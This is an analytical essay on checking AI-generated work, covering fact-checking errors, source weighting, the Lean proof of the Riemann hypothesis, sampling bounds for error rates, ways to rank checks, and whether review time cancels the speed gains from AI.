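In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) separated the first two failures by testing one small model on 293 claims. They first gave it tiny collections in which the right passages were easy to find. A single search found all the necessary evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that were clearly true or false, although the model had been given the complete evidence for 33 of them.

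In one of these cases, the claim was that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions to their country. The system retrieved a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions, and the model's written reasoning correctly concluded that the claim was false. But the model then gave the verdict "supported". An automatic rule detected that no passage supported this verdict and changed it to "not enough information". Such rules caused 18 of the 33 errors.

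When the same system had to search about 20 million Wikipedia passages or large archives of web pages, its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. More elaborate search methods, including an agent that chose its own searches, did not restore the lost accuracy.

Retrieval matters more when the evidence is hard to find. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) compared systems on four sets of claims. Replacing the retrieved passages with human-selected evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points. In one set, the systems had to check social-media claims about climate against 394,269 scientific abstracts. There, the retrieved passages made the language models less accurate than they were with no evidence. Those models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at ignoring irrelevant passages.

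Weak retrieval can also produce false alarms. When Zhou and Lin replaced their trusted references with the results of a simple keyword search, the models still rejected nearly all the false scientific claims, but they accepted only about 30% of the true ones, down from about 60%. A reviewer using such a system would have to check many correct statements by hand.

Models can give a flawed source too much weight even when they can recognise the flaw. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models a workplace chat in which four sources gave conflicting estimates. In one version, a source reported a customer retention rate with a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide, more than 50 times too narrow for its sample of 2,400. When the models reviewed this source alone, they identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. When they combined all four sources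 into one estimate, they mostly ignored it. Across three subjects, impossible statistics added about three-quarters as much to a source's influence as valid ones did.

Telling the models exactly which statistical checks to make did not solve the problem. Some then trusted the impossible statistics less, but they also trusted valid ones less. Checking each source separately before combining them might help, though the models also criticised every sound source when they reviewed it alone.

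Several sources can agree because they all repeat the same mistake. Suppose three websites give the UK average as 4.6 falls per 1,000 bed days, and all three copied it from one faulty article. The second and third websites add no evidence, just as a second reviewer who always agrees with the first adds none. *Attacks by Content* (2025) warns that misleading claims are often repeated and that false documents from different sources tend to cluster.

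AI-written text can add to the repetition. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) found that when models' output was fed back to them as source material, complete false claims appeared more often in the new text, though with less open endorsement. *GauntletScore* (2026) describes a fact-checker that counts evidence with a shared origin only once. A person can do the same by tracing each figure back to whoever measured it.

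### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

An extreme recent case of external checking is an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The mathematician Levent Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. At Fagan's rate of about 150 lines an hour, an inspection team would need more than 50 years of full-time work to read it.

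Programs checked it within a day. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one checker accepted the full proof in just over three minutes on 64 processor threads, and another took about 28 minutes on 80. These times do not include compiling the 17 million lines, which is a larger job. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics, which human experts review.) The certificate covers four points:

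- the formal statement of the hypothesis is right
- the code compiles without errors
- the theorem it proves is exactly that statement
- the proof is valid.

Proof checkers can have bugs too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in such bugs in 2026, when people used powerful AI models to look for them. The communities therefore ran several checkers written by different people in different programming languages. Eckhardt and Lee explained that separately written programs can still fail on the same input. But two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof.

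A person has to confirm the first of the four points, that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, because no checker can. Here the statement is a few lines long. It is that every zero of the zeta function, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part 1/2. It also excludes the point 1. People who understand Lean and number theory can read those lines and the definitions they rely on. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) included a formal statement and was published 16 months before the proof appeared, so nobody wrote that statement to suit the proof.

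A small mistake can change what a formal statement means. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The example looks right, but it says "natural numbers", which include 0 in Lean, so setting a, b and c to 0 makes the statement false. Lean would reject any proof of it, so someone would eventually find the mistake. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because Lean would accept a valid proof of it. For example, a statement named "Fermat's Last Theorem" might cover only n = 4, a case that Fermat himself proved.

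In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of which came with Lean code. According to Xena Project, the code for about 38 of those 290 does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who sees only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code states the main theorem.

Some statements are also much longer than the Riemann hypothesis. Someone confirming the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem in algebra, would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions. That is far less than the proof, but too much for a quick look.

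### What a clean sample shows

When a document is too long to check in full, a reviewer can check a random sample. If a share q of the claims is wrong, the chance that k randomly chosen claims are all right is (1 − q)ᵏ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that remains plausible after a clean sample, with 95% confidence:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

With 30 claims checked, q is 9.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of claims checked gives a close approximation, 10%. If the document makes 300 claims, about 27 of them could still be wrong. To bring the limit q below 1%, the reviewer would have to check 299 claims without finding an error.

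The formula assumes that the check catches every error in the sample. If the check catches only 60% of errors, finding none in 30 claims shows only that the error rate is below about 16%.

A clean sample gives little assurance when a single error could do serious harm. A small random sample will probably miss one wrong dose, just as it would probably miss a single fake in a long reference list. A hospital should therefore check every dose and use sampling for statements where an occasional error matters less. Sampling is also useful for comparing suppliers or deciding whether a type of document needs a full review, because these decisions depend on the overall error rate.

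### An hour on the sample briefing

Suppose a reviewer has one hour for the briefing on falls and doesn't know which of its claims are wrong. They can rank the possible checks by the harm each is likely to prevent per minute:

priority = chance of an error × harm if it goes unnoticed ÷ minutes needed

The inputs below are invented. Harm runs from 0 to 100, where 100 means the board approves a useless or harmful programme.

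| Check | Chance of an error | Harm | Minutes | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up the ward figures | 10% | 20 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Compare the 6-PACK claim with the trial's abstract | 15% | 100 | 8 | 1.9 |
| Look up the UK average in a published record | 15% | 60 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Search for Hallam and Pryce | 10% | 40 | 3 | 1.3 |
| Look for omitted results in the full education trial and later reviews | 20% | 100 | 25 | 0.8 |
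| Run a spelling checker | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Recalculate the rate of 5.6 from the bed-day records | 5% | 60 | 15 | 0.2 |
| Compare the total with the incident log | 10% | 20 | 15 | 0.1 |

All eight checks would take 74 minutes, so the reviewer has to drop at least one. Checking the incident log seems the least useful until the first check shows that the ward figures don't match the total. That mismatch raises the chance of an error to 100% and the priority of checking the log to 1.3, the same as that of the search for Hallam and Pryce.

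The reviewer then has time for everything except recalculating the rate, and finishes in 59 minutes. The reviewer can find all six planted errors within the hour if the search for omitted results finds the review by Bunn and colleagues or the same figures elsewhere. The reviewer should tell the board that nobody has checked the rate, especially since it would rise to about 5.9 if the log also shows 224 falls, the sum of the wards' figures.

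Other reviewers would choose different inputs, but the ranking is fairly stable. For example, halving the chance of an omission would not change which seven checks fit within the hour. Reviewers can also use what is known about models' errors to set the inputs, such as by assigning a higher chance of error to a rarely published figure like the UK average than to a widely repeated fact.

### Whether checking cancels the time AI saves

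If a person has to check everything an AI writes, using it may save them no time. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that the tasks most worth delegating are also the hardest to verify, because a reviewer has to reconstruct the author's reasoning before judging it.

Some of the best evidence for this objection comes from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which studied 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Experts estimated that the tasks took them 404 minutes on average. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast, but reviewing its work took an expert 109 minutes. If the expert also redid every task where GPT-5's version was not better than a human's, the speed-up fell to 1.12 times with one attempt by the model and 1.39 times with repeated attempts. With the older GPT-4o, one attempt made the work slower overall.

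This calculation probably understates the savings. Many drafts that lose to an expert's version are still usable or need only a small correction. The review times also come from graders who were comparing several versions of the work. Lijo calculates that if correcting a failed draft took no time, the speed-up with GPT-5 would be about 3.6 times. Newer models' drafts should need fewer corrections, but as long as review takes 109 minutes, no model can make the job more than 3.7 times as fast.

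Some work, however, is much harder to produce than to check. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) describes an AI-assisted solution to a mathematical problem that had been open for nearly 15 years. Asking models to criticise the solution did not catch every error, and the human review was "extremely tedious" but still far less work than producing the proof from scratch. The Riemann proof is a more extreme example, since a program can check it in minutes.

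According to *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), the time it takes to check a draft depends on how new the content is, what evidence is available, how much the reviewer knows and what would happen if the content were wrong. The draft's length is a poor guide to checking time, so asking the model for the source passage, data and code behind each claim can save more time than asking for a shorter draft.

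Skipping checks saves time too, but someone else may have to deal with the errors. Lijo divides the minutes saved per task by the number of extra errors per task to find the break-even time for fixing an error. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks, it is worth using only if an average error takes less than 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes to fix.

Lijo applies this to an experiment with management consultants, in which the researchers had chosen a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants who had GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26 minutes instead of 38, but only 60% of them got the right answer, compared with 84.5% of those working without it. The time saved was worthwhile only if a wrong answer wasted less than about 47 minutes. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) measures the cost of checking AI-written code relative to the cost of generating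 it. For the same reason, it warns that a low ratio can mean that people are skipping tests or approving changes without reading them.

Reviewers check less when they believe a draft is reliable. In Lijo's experiment, 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When the AI reviewer was given this rate, it let none of the errors through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. Its instructions said that each look-up took 3 minutes and each escaped error caused 600 minutes of later work. By those figures, checking less saved about 21 minutes per brief but caused an average of 135 minutes of later work.

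Checking can also waste time. A model wrote 140 of these briefs, and every figure was correct before Lijo planted errors. Its error rate was probably below 2.1%, by the sampling formula. At the stated costs, looking up all nine figures is worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error. A manager could therefore reasonably stop reviewing briefs of this kind, but a different kind would need its own audit first.
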